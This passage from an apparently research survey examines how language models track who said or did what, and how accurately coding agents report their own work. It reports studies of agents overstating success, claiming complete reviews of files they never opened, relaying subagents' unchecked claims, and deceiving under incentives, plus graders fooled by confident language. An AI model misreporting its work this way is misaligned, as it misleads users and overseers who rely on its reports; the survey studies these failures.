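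Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96.2% of these questions correctly for the original recordings, but got both the original and altered versions right only 47.6% of the time. Since it missed 3.8% of the originals, it scored at most about 51% on the altered versions. GPT-4o's audio model fell from 80.0% to 15.7%, and the open model Qwen3-Omni from 59.5% to 8.6%. Random guessing would get both right 4% of the time.

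When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on other voice-swapped recordings without changing the part that encodes audio, its score for both versions rose to 70.8%. The encoded audio must already have contained much of the information needed to tell the voices apart, but the untrained model made little use of it. Its lower score is therefore unlikely to mean simply that the cloned voices were hard to recognise.

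Researchers can separate audio-processing errors from language-model errors by replacing the audio with a correct transcript that labels every speaker. *M3-SLU* (2025) reports that this gave the best scores on a question-answering task, so the audio caused much of the difficulty there. But on a task that required matching utterances to speakers, models failed to distinguish the speakers accurately even with correct transcripts.

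### Group chats with many participants

In a text chat, every message carries its author's name, so mistakes about who said what can't come from mishearing. For *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated a year of group chats for each of five workplace projects. A project had about 38 participants and 10,000 messages, spread over several chats.

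Gemini 3 Flash read a project's whole history and answered 97.7% of questions about a single fact correctly. Its accuracy was only 26.5% when it had to follow a person's work across several messages, for example to find what the owner of one task did next. With only the relevant messages in front of it, it scored 88.4% on the same questions, and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 2.4% to 98.0%. (The abstract gives 26% as the score with the evidence supplied, but the detailed results show that it is the score without it.)

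Average accuracy fell from 54.5% for questions about one chat to 19.7% for questions about three. Hu and colleagues conclude that attribution across groups is the main difficulty. But a question about three chats also requires finding more messages, unless the evidence is supplied, so the models may have confused the speakers or missed some of the messages.

Many agents search a memory system that stores parts of their history instead of rereading all of it. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems with questions whose answers can depend on who is asking. For example, "token" may mean a piece of text to one engineer and a login credential to another. The best memory system averaged 46.0%, and a simple keyword search scored 43.2%. No system exceeded 27.1% on questions about decisions that had changed. The scores are low partly because the benchmark includes only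 questions that a baseline system had failed to answer.

GPT-5 wrote all the answers, but most of the errors came from the memory search that ran first, which missed the relevant message in 41% to 79% of questions, depending on the system. In another 7% to 24%, GPT-5 received the message and still answered wrongly.

Yang and colleagues point to memory systems designed for one user, in which a new statement overwrites an old one that conflicts with it. If Alice prefers Monday and Bob prefers Tuesday, such a system may replace Monday with Tuesday, as if one person had changed their mind. The language model can't recover Alice's preference once it is gone from memory.

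### Telling its own assignment from another agent's

An agent in a group has to distinguish its own instructions from everyone else's. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) studied this by linking the key-value caches of two copies of the same model. A key-value cache is an internal memory that holds the keys and values the model has computed for the text so far. Some multi-agent systems share these caches instead of sending text.

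Each copy read a private card about choosing a delivery service. In one example, the card for a copy called Theta told it to prioritise reliability, while the card for its partner, Lambda, told it to prioritise speed. Only Lambda's card mentioned a $6 surcharge on Thursdays. Xu then let Theta's attention heads read Lambda's cache as well as Theta's own, so that each head's output was

*o* = *o*<sub>own</sub> + β(*o*<sub>partner</sub> − *o*<sub>own</sub>), where β = *wZ*<sub>partner</sub> / (*Z*<sub>own</sub> + *wZ*<sub>partner</sub>)

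Here *o*<sub>own</sub> and *o*<sub>partner</sub> are the head's outputs from each cache alone, and each *Z* is the total attention that cache receives before scaling. At *w* = 1, the caches count equally. If both receive the same attention, half of the output comes from Lambda's cache at *w* = 1 and two thirds at *w* = 2.

Theta gave the right surcharge in every answer, so it had received Lambda's information. But when Xu asked which priority Theta had received at the start, Theta named Lambda's priority in 49.3% of answers with Qwen3-4B and 49.1% with Llama-3.1-8B. It never did this without the link. At double weight, the rates were 95.8% and 85.1%.

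A model that ignored ownership would produce a rate near one half, because each priority was Theta's as often as Lambda's. When Xu swapped the two, the priority that had won before still tended to win. The receiver hardly used Lambda's name, even though it was in the cache.

In these runs, the two caches had the same token positions. Moving Lambda's cache to the positions just before Theta's reduced the false claims to 5.0% in Qwen but only to 43.4% in Llama. Yet the move did not help Qwen identify which priority belonged to whom. When Xu asked it for Lambda's priority, it answered correctly 12.8% of the time, down from 17.3% before the move.

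Labels based on order of mention may be part of the cause. The cards share a layout, so both copies may have given the same label to priorities on the same line of each card. Moving the cache would not change these labels, which fits the result for Llama but not for Qwen. This explanation is a guess, because Xu did not examine the activations.

The 49% figure is weak evidence about ordinary chat, where agents exchange text. Xu also tested a short written message from Lambda, placed after Theta's card. When the message carried Lambda's name, neither model gave Lambda's priority as its own. Without the name, Qwen did so in 14.6% of answers and Llama never did. The experiment is a reason for caution about systems that share caches, although it covered only two small models and a link that Xu built for the purpose.

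### How models mark their own messages

Chat software surrounds each message with markers that give its role, usually system, user or assistant (the model itself). In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same neutral text in each role and compared the activations in 25 open models.

They looked for a self-index, a difference that sets the assistant version apart while the user and system versions stay close together. Thirteen models had one. When the researchers asked who had written the message, seven models answered "you" clearly more often for the assistant version, and all seven were among the 13. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this would be

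C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* models from *n*.

Li and colleagues then edited eight directions per layer in six of these models. Giving the model's own message the values from the user version cut the rate of "you" answers to at most 7%. The opposite edit made models claim the user's message as their own more often, by varying amounts. The edits also changed how models played a guessing game in which the right move depends on who wrote an earlier message, though no one asks the models who wrote it. The models were therefore using the mark for more than answering questions about authorship.

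The mark can depend on small details of formatting. The software for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning section to the model's earlier messages. When the model answered without reasoning, removing that section lowered the probability it gave to "you" for its own messages from 0.79 to 0.10.

These results apply to ordinary chat more directly than Xu's do, because the models used their normal message formats. But they cover only how a model distinguishes itself from everyone else. If a group chat puts Alice's and Bob's messages in the user role, the self-index separates both from the model's messages but not from each other. To tell Alice from Bob, the model needs their names or another cue, perhaps including the slots that Qwen3-32B has for the current and previous entity.

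### The parts of a commitment

A promise is harder to represent than the contents of a box because it has several parts. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-part definition. The table shows those parts for an agent that tells Alice, "Once the tests pass, I'll deploy the service by Friday."

| Part | In the example | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | The agent | The notes assign the work to another agent |
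| Whom they owe | Alice | The agent asks Bob whether he still wants it |
| Condition | The tests pass | The agent deploys before they pass |
| Action | Deploying the service | The agent deploys a different service |
| Release | Alice cancels | The agent deploys anyway |
| Time window | By Friday | The agent deploys on Monday |

The model has to bind all six parts to the same promise. If Bob is also waiting for a deployment with a different condition, a model that swaps the two conditions could make both deployments happen at the wrong time, even if it doesn't change any names.

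A promise can fail because the agent bound one of its parts wrongly, forgot the promise, lacked the means to keep it or chose to break it. These failures may look the same to Alice, since her service isn't running on Friday in any of them.

### Promises an agent can't keep

A chatbot without a scheduler can't keep a promise like "I'll remind you tomorrow" because it won't run again until the user writes to it. Tang and colleagues call such a promise an empty commitment. They gave models 293 requests for later actions, such as reminders and calls from staff, in five setups. One had no tools, another had basic tools such as a clock, and the other three had the basic tools plus a scheduler, a memory or a way to contact human staff.

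Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which had no tools and were not told about their limits, failed in 45.9% of their responses. They promised something they could not do in 37.2% of responses and reported an action they had not taken in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, but it also judged all the responses, including its own.

The 45.9% failure rate may be too high. People who checked a sample found that the judge had counted some honest refusals and clarifying questions as failures. Correcting these errors alone would leave the rate at 31.5% or higher. The researchers also wrote roughly half of the requests themselves, and these led to more failures than requests from existing collections.

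Telling the open models about their limits reduced the failure rate to 25.0%, so a lack of information about the software explains many of the empty promises. Even with a scheduler available, models did not make the tool call for 7.6% of the promises that required one.

Most of these promises involve no binding error, because the person, action and time match what the user asked for. An exception is a chatbot that says "A colleague will call you back" when it can't contact any colleagues. Like the meeting notes about Bob, this statement assigns someone an obligation they never accepted.

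### Who may cancel a promise?

In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) put agents in scripted team chats. For example, Alice asks the agent to book a room once the agenda is final, and the agent agrees. In some chats, someone then cancels the request. Later, the agent gets an automatic notice that the agenda is final and has to decide whether to book the room.

Wei and colleagues say that a person has standing if they can release the agent from its promise. For a promise *c* to a person *y*, the people with standing are

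St(*c*) = {*y*} ∪ {anyone *y* named to decide on *c*} ∪ {anyone the operator's policy lets release *c*}

Seniority alone doesn't entitle Alice's manager to cancel her booking, but a junior colleague can cancel it if Alice has left the decision to them.

The researchers wrote 15 versions that vary who speaks and how. They combined each version with two policies, two delays, eight kinds of task and three wordings, which made 1,440 episodes. They used a quarter of these for development and reported results on the other 1,080.

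An agent can err by dropping a promise when someone without the authority to cancel it tries to, or by carrying out a promise after a valid cancellation. An agent that never drops a promise avoids the first error but always makes the second, so the researchers measured both. They also included episodes in which nobody cancels. The table shows the results when the instructions did not say who may cancel.

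| Model | Dropped when nobody cancelled | Dropped on the word of someone without standing | Carried out after a valid cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 67% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 19% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 32% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 4% |
| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 58% | 21% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 28% | 0% |

Llama-3.1-8B dropped promises just as often when nobody had cancelled them, so its dropped promises don't show that it lets anyone cancel. The first column also includes failures other than forgetting. In one task, Alice asks for an announcement without supplying its text, and several models asked for the text instead of posting anything.

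Qwen3.5-9B often acknowledged a cancellation and then made the booking anyway when the notice arrived. This is an outdated-value error, in which the model acts on the promise's old status, "open". The larger Qwen model rarely did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague who had no authority to cancel it told the model directly not to go ahead. gpt-6.1-sol did the same in 83% of runs, although it usually checked with Alice when the colleague only hinted.

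To find the cause, Wei and colleagues gave the agents missing information. When they explained to Qwen3.8-27B that only the person who received a promise, or someone that person names, can release it, the rate of wrongly dropped promises fell from 64% to 37%. When they instead gave it a reminder naming the person, the rate fell to 10%. The experiment doesn't show whether the reminder supplied a binding the model lacked or prompted it to use one it already had.

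The same reminder made three of the smaller models carry out more cancelled promises. Gemma's rate rose from 53% to 74% because the reminder still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. Adding the cancellation to the reminder lowered the rate to 32%. An agent therefore needs to track whom it made each promise to and whether the promise still stands.

In another version, Alice cancels and a colleague then tells the agent to go ahead after all. Five of the six models went ahead in 67% to 100% of runs, and gpt-6.1-sol went ahead in 8%. The colleague is trying to change the situation just by asserting something, as the player in NCP-Bench does.

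### Commitments as task state

*NeuroState-Bench* (Jia, 2026) also measures commitments, but here the word means information that an agent must preserve during a task, such as a rule or a current value. The benchmark has 144 tasks and 306 side questions about this information. Eighteen of the tasks test entity binding, for example by introducing a near-identical entity that the agent could mistake for the right one.

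Jia tested 32 combinations of a model and the software around it. Ranking them by their answers to the side questions instead of by task success moved 31 of them, by an average of about seven places. An agent can therefore finish a task correctly and still give wrong answers about the facts the result should depend on. In one task about eligible couriers, an agent picked the right courier but got no credit on any of the three side questions.

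The scores for the side questions are less reliable than the rankings. People reviewed 96 answers that the automatic marking had rejected and found that 45 were correct and 15 were unclear. Many of the unclear answers came from tasks about binding. After the reviewed answers were corrected, 30 or 31 combinations were still in a different place. Each side question was also a separate query with the full task text, so the answer doesn't show what the agent relied on while doing the task.

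### Which failures can the benchmarks tell apart?

| Benchmark | Wrong binding | Forgetting | Lack of means | Choice to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wei and colleagues | Partly: status and who may cancel | Partly: episodes with no cancellation | No, the agent always has the tools | No |
| Jia | Partly: task facts, not promises | Partly: tasks with a delayed goal | No | No |

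Other researchers have studied two of the gaps. Tang and colleagues cite PM-Bench and TriggerBench, which test whether an agent later acts on an intention, and a study by Shi and colleagues in which models broke public promises for their own gain. To show that an agent chose to break a promise, a test would need to check that the agent could still report the promise and had the means to keep it. If the agent then broke the promise more often when a reward for breaking it was added, forgetting would be an unlikely explanation.

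None of the three benchmarks tests for the mistake in the meeting notes. Wei and colleagues' benchmark comes closest, but each of its episodes follows only one promise, so the agent can't confuse it with another. A better test would have the agent promise one room to Alice and another to Bob, then have Alice cancel hers. An agent that books only Alice's room has probably confused the two promises. If it books both rooms, it has probably lost track of the cancellation. If it books neither, it may have applied the cancellation to both promises or lost track of the one to Bob.

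## Are agents' reports of their own work accurate?

When an agent finishes a task, it writes a work report, a message about what it did and found. The user often reads only this report. The software around the model also keeps an action log of every tool call and its result, so researchers can check the report against the log.

Most of the entities in an agent's work report are files, branches, servers and versions, and the attributes are what the agent did to them or learned about them. "I fixed the bug in version 12" may be false because the agent fixed nothing or because the fix doesn't work. The claim is a binding error if the agent did fix the bug, but in version 13.

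### How many reports contain false claims

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly picked 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They took one work report from each session where they could, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records up to that point, and another checked the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, but not merely because there was no test.

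Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Most individual claims were accurate. Yang and colleagues tested an automatic checker on 2,356 of the claims, and the scores they give imply that about one in five was unfaithful.

Within this sample, the 37% is more likely to be too low than too high, because the researchers treated a report as accurate when they could not determine whether its doubtful claims were true. It is not an estimate for all coding agents, since the developers had chosen to publish their sessions and most of them used Claude.

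### What the false claims are about

To classify the errors, Yang and colleagues needed claims that were certainly wrong, so they used a different sample. They drew it from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these. Yang and colleagues kept the cases where the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, and they could classify 339 claims. The shares in the table add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

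| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", when some controls on the page still worked the old way |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | Reporting 14 pending to-do files when there were 10 |
| Faulty explanations | 42 | 12.4% | Presenting a guess about why an audio player was silent as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | Crediting an edit to a part of the interface that the agent had not edited |

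Most overstated claims of success described unfinished work. In 110 claims, the agent called something complete when a required part was missing. In another 71, the software failed under a condition the agent had said it would handle. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would run it, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

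Only the 28 cases of misattributed evidence look like binding errors. Three gave the wrong source for a piece of information, 13 credited work or results to the wrong object, and 12 credited them to the wrong version or state of the right object.

### A fix in the wrong place and a health check for the wrong version

In one of these cases, an agent wrote a fix for a project's release process, pushed it to a branch (a separate line of changes), and told the user that the fix was "already on that PR". A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a branch into the main project. This one had merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix, so the merge did not include the fix.

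In the log, the fix is paired with the branch, but in the report it is paired with the merged pull request. The two are easy to confuse because the pull request came from that branch, and anything the agent pushed to the branch while the request was open became part of it. The claim would therefore have been true earlier in the day, so this is also an outdated-value error. But if the agent never checked whether the request had merged, the cause was missing information rather than losing track of what it had read.

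In a second, cleaner example, an agent pushed a fix to a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The log did contain a healthy result, but it was for an older version. Later checks found the old process still running and the new build not yet started. The agent had recorded *healthy* with the correct version, but in its report it applied the attribute to the version the user cared about.

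Readers have trouble noticing such errors because the usual checks pass. If an agent invents a fix, a reader who looks for it will find nothing. But in the first case the fix is on the branch, with the right name and contents, and in the health report case the service works. To catch the error, the reader has to compare two records that each look fine, such as the version named in the health result and the version the agent had just pushed. Nothing prompts the reader to do this, and the old bug may not reappear for days.

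Overstated success is not always easy to separate from other errors. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to a branch in the main repository, but the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy. Yang and colleagues class this as overstated success because the requested branch never received the work, but the agent could also have confused the two branches.

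The same mismatch between what an agent tested and what it reported on appears in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark where agents build other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered was different from every version it had run.

### Claiming to have read unread files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called OverclaimBench to study a simpler kind of claim. They asked agents to review a large set of files and then checked which files the agents had opened. The five tasks were a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a review of 240 mathematical proofs and a plan drawn from a software team's backlog. The prompts applied no pressure and asked each agent to explain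 how it had scoped its review.

The researchers tested eight commercial models in their makers' own command-line tools and four open models in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. A file counted as opened if at least one line found only in that file appeared in a tool result, whether it was read by the main agent or by a subagent (another agent to which the main agent had handed part of the work). Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, received the list of unopened files and judged what the agent had told the user about how much it had covered.

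The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each set of files. The table shows how often agents failed to report them.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread without mentioning it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

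Agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they misled the reader by claiming a complete review or not disclosing the gap. The rate of misleading reports among runs with unread files ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also differed in how they misled. Opus 5 always said something about its coverage, but in 36 of 100 runs it falsely claimed to have read everything. Grok-4.6 made that claim in only 8 runs but did not mention the gap in 54.

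Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The comparison pools five tasks of different difficulty, so part of the difference may arise because agents left reviews incomplete more often on some tasks than on others. But reading clearly mattered, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that disclosed unread files missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

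### Why most of these are not binding errors

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. Smyth and colleagues found that each set of files would have fit in the context windows of all eight commercial models. The largest set would have filled 76% of the smallest window, and no other set more than 27%. So the agents stopped early even though they had room to read everything.

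A binding error pairs a fact with the wrong entity. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened is making a different kind of error, because it has no facts from that file to attach to another one. Its claim is about its own work, and nothing in its context supports it.

Binding failures don't seem to be the main reason agents falsely claim to have reviewed everything. *Read* and *unread* are attributes of files, so an agent that has opened 230 of 240 proofs might lose track of which ten are left. But it's hard to lose track of 200 unread files, so if binding were the main cause, false claims should be much rarer when most of the material is unread. Instead, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

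Some agents also read a defect and failed to report it. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and then approved the proof. The model had apparently replaced the written step with the version it learned in training. This mistake differs from attributing one proof's step to another, but in both cases the user gets a description that doesn't match the proof.

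OverclaimBench's rates of overclaiming apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thoroughness, partly because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler sets of files, and refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. An agent asked to fix one function would have far fewer chances to overclaim in this way.

### Handing work to subagents

Agents can split a long review among subagents. Smyth and colleagues required this in some of a further 1,200 runs with six of the models and prohibited it in the rest. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

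| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews that misled | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reviews, out of 600 | 276 | 183 |

Delegating to subagents made the reviews better and reduced the number of misleading reports by a third. But when a review was still incomplete, the user was even less likely to learn about it. The increase in the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports came from the Claude models. For Claude Fable 5, for example, that share rose from 64.9% to 100%, though only 22 of its reviews were incomplete when it had to delegate. For the GPT models, it was already above 90% without subagents.

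One possible reason is that the main agent reads only what its subagents send back. If a subagent skips three files and reports that it has finished, the main agent may repeat the claim because it has no information to the contrary. Smyth and colleagues did not separate such cases from those where the main agent had information about the skipped work. They cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

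In a small check of a working multi-agent system, *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-examined ten claims that a problem in the code had been fixed, and four failed. Other agents in the system read these claims. An agent that relies on a false claim that a safeguard is active may skip its own precautions, so the error can affect work that the agent that made the claim never touched.

An agent that repeats a subagent's claim may pair every file with the right result but omit the source of the claim. If it shortens "the subagent reported that the tests passed" to "the tests passed", the user can no longer tell that nobody checked. This is similar to the meeting notes that attribute a promise to the wrong speaker, except that here the source is missing altogether.

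### What reports leave out

A report can also mislead by leaving things out, though some omission is unavoidable. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured omissions in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, the collection Yang and colleagues also used. On average, the claims in a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. When a model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

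The first figure mainly reflects how short reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. A session with those numbers could score at most 4/59, or about 7%, even with an excellent report. Users don't need to hear about every file search. The more useful result is that coverage was only 1.6 percentage points lower in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so low coverage is not a sign that the work went badly.

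Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. They converted the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* into sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and executing. They then used the longest common subsequence (LCS), the largest number of steps that appear in two sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed:

- divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|
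- drift towards the plan = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

Here |*P*| and |*R*| are the numbers of steps in the plan and the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and stops, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Two of the three planned steps are in the log, so divergence is 1/3. Both reported steps are in the plan, but only one is in the log, so drift is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

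Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median drift was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But drift rose with divergence, with a correlation of 0.55, so the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports tended to resemble the plan rather than the log.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If every planned step is in the log in the right order, any steps that the report shares with the plan are in the log too, so drift cannot be above zero. The more planned steps are missing from the log, the higher drift can be. Drift would tend to increase somewhat even if the reports listed random steps. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but this does not remove the link.

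If the drift is real, it looks like an outdated-value error, since the plan is an earlier account that later events made outdated. It could equally come from a tendency to write tidy stories. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich state that their data do not show intent or explain the cause.

One of their measures, a language model's judgment of whether the log supported each claim, failed validation. The model rated 35.3% of claims unsupported, but when the researchers judged 99 claims by hand, they agreed with it on only 56%. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model rated 67% of these claims supported, and the researchers 36%. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the 35.3% figure. The step that extracted plans from the agents' messages passed its check, scoring 0.81 against a threshold of 0.75.

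### How much could binding explain?

The best starting point for an estimate is that 8.3% of unfaithful claims misattributed evidence. If the same share held in the randomly sampled reports, where about a fifth of all claims were unfaithful, roughly one claim in 60 would have the form of a binding error.

The true share could be lower, because the category describes the form of a mistake, not its cause. The agent that placed its fix in a merged pull request may never have checked the request's status. The 12 claims about the wrong version or state are the most doubtful for this reason. Without them, 16 claims remain, or 4.7%.

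There are stronger reasons to think that 8.3% is too low. The taxonomy includes only claims that a user noticed and an agent admitted were false. Users discover an overstated success as soon as they try a feature and it fails, but real evidence attached to the wrong version can go unnoticed indefinitely. If users were only a third as likely to catch misattributed evidence as other false claims, the 28 cases would represent 84, and the share would be 84 out of 395, or 21%. Nobody has measured how likely users are to notice each kind, so the factor of three is only an illustration. Some overstated successes, like the push to the wrong branch, may also have started as binding errors.

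Binding errors might therefore account for roughly 5% to 20% of false claims about coding work. The share would be larger only if many of the claims about unfinished work were actually binding errors. It is probably much smaller in tasks like those in OverclaimBench.

Records of real sessions can't narrow this range much. Tang and colleagues tried to assign a cause to each episode, but 48.17% of the causes they recorded for misreported work were marked as undetermined. The label closest to a tracking failure, the loss of earlier context, applied to only 4.30% of all episodes. But that label covers forgotten instructions and decisions, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that remembered two results and swapped them.

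### Do agents learn to look successful?

The leading rival explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. If a grader reads a confident report without checking the log, an agent that falsely claims to have finished gets the same reward as one that has. Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this could lead to overclaiming. The agent may learn to satisfy the grader instead of the user. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so training never taught them to prefer doing the work over claiming it. Their experiments did not test either explanation.

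Language models used as graders seem easily misled by confident claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies runs where the agent claimed success but the final state of the system showed failure. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the best of five judge models scored 0.65 at detecting such runs, where guessing would score 0.5. The judges relied on confident closing language instead of checking what had changed in the system. Training on their verdicts would tend to reward that language.

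The direction of the errors also suggests that incentives play a role. If an agent merely confuses two files, it should sometimes report a failure for work that succeeded. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. This comparison does not depend on user complaints, which would be rare for work that turned out better than reported.

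Besides relying on small numbers, the argument is limited because weak binding and a bias towards good news could together produce the same one-sided errors. An agent that has lost track of which version passed its tests may write the most common ending for a report, which in ordinary text is probably a claim of success.

Experiments that give agents an incentive to misreport are better at separating deception from binding errors. *DecepEval* (2026) compared agents under neutral conditions with agents that had such an incentive, and found more deception under the incentive in all three of its tasks. In one case, the agent was instructed to confirm independently that access had been revoked before marking the job complete. It correctly noted that it had been unable to confirm this, then reported success when a prompt urged it to. Confusion about which result belonged to which job can't explain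 this, because the agent had just stated the facts correctly.

The agents in OverclaimBench gave misleading reports without such a prompt, so pressure at the time of the task isn't necessary. Habits from training are therefore the most plausible main cause, though researchers have not yet shown this by changing the training and measuring the reports.

### Is a mistaken report dishonest?

A lie is ordinarily a statement that the speaker believes to be false. An agent that wrongly pairs *healthy* with the new version, and then reports that the new version is healthy, is therefore mistaken rather than dishonest. Its report still misleads the user as much as a lie would.

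Many studies deliberately set the agent's beliefs aside. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, define deception by comparing the report with the log. Let Φ be 1 if the evidence indicates that the agent achieved its goal *g* and 0 if it does not. Deception occurs when

Φ(report, *g*) > Φ(log, *g*)

This definition is useful for counting false reports, but the "deployed and healthy" message meets it even if the agent only read the wrong line. Smyth and colleagues therefore avoid the word "deception" and count overclaims without inferring intent. The formula also misses a report that names the wrong file when the task succeeded, because both values are then 1.

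One test by Guo and colleagues shows how similar the two kinds of error can look. They asked agents about a file the agents could not open and left a readable file with a similar name in the same folder. Agents often answered from the readable file without mentioning the substitution, and GLM-4.5 did so in 90% of cases. This looks exactly like a binding error, since the answer credits one file's contents to another. But the agents had received an error message when they tried to open the right file, and they either ignored it or left it out of their answers.

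The log can help to tell a mistake from a lie. If it never contained the true fact, the agent may have been careless in asserting something it had not checked, but it wasn't hiding anything. If the fact was there, researchers can ask the agent for it directly, then see whether a reward makes false reports more common, as in the test for deliberately broken promises. An agent that gives the wrong version when asked has probably confused the two versions. A right answer does not prove intent, since the agent may have failed to use what it knew. Binding errors should become more common when names are similar or results are close together in the log. None of these studies varied both the reward and the similarity.

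Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 makes some of these distinctions, with separate scores for false completion claims, misrepresented inputs, important omissions and intentional deception in simulated conversations. Mythos 5.1 did better than earlier models on the first two and about the same on most of the others. Anthropic also found signs of "knowing fabrication" in the model's internal activity, as it had in earlier models, so not all inaccurate reports are mistakes.

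The rate depends heavily on how it is measured. The same document reports that, during training, a classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes for reports that contradicted what the model had done, compared with 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6 in the same environments. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37% of reports. These results are compatible because the classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence, and the tasks also differed.

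### Why one remedy would not fix both

Rewarding honest reports trains an agent to state what it has represented. If it has represented the wrong pairing, its honest report will still be false. If the agent in the health-check case attributed the result to the new version, it had no reason to add a warning. In that case, rewarding it for admitting failure would not have helped, because it had not detected the failure.

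Better binding would not eliminate overclaiming either, because an agent could keep a perfect record of which 40 files it had not opened and still claim to have reviewed them all. Similarly, in the experiment with subagents, the agents did more of the work but were no more open about what remained. Incentives are also hard to fix. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which came after that change, misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The rate might have been higher without the change, which did not target tasks like reviewing files.

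A remedy for one problem can hide the other. If training penalises every false statement equally, an agent that often confuses versions can avoid the penalty by not naming them. In the case above, "The service is healthy" would have been true, but the user would have been just as likely to assume that the fix was running, and would have had no version number to check.

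## What reduces binding errors?

Developers can try to reduce binding errors by changing how a model is trained, changing the text it reads and writes, or checking a report before anyone relies on it. Few studies of these remedies count binding errors separately. Most measure accuracy on a tracking task, contradictions in stories, or false claims of every kind, so their results are only a rough measure of how much binding improved.

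### Training on code

Kim and Schuster guessed in 2023 that training on code helped GPT-3.5 track objects as they were moved between boxes. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal tested this idea on pairs of open models. Each pair was a base model and a version its developers had trained further on code.

| Base model | All questions: base | After code training | Box changed twice: base | After code training |
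|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.3% | 31.9% | 7.9% | 12.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 33.3% | 54.8% | 16.0% | 32.9% |
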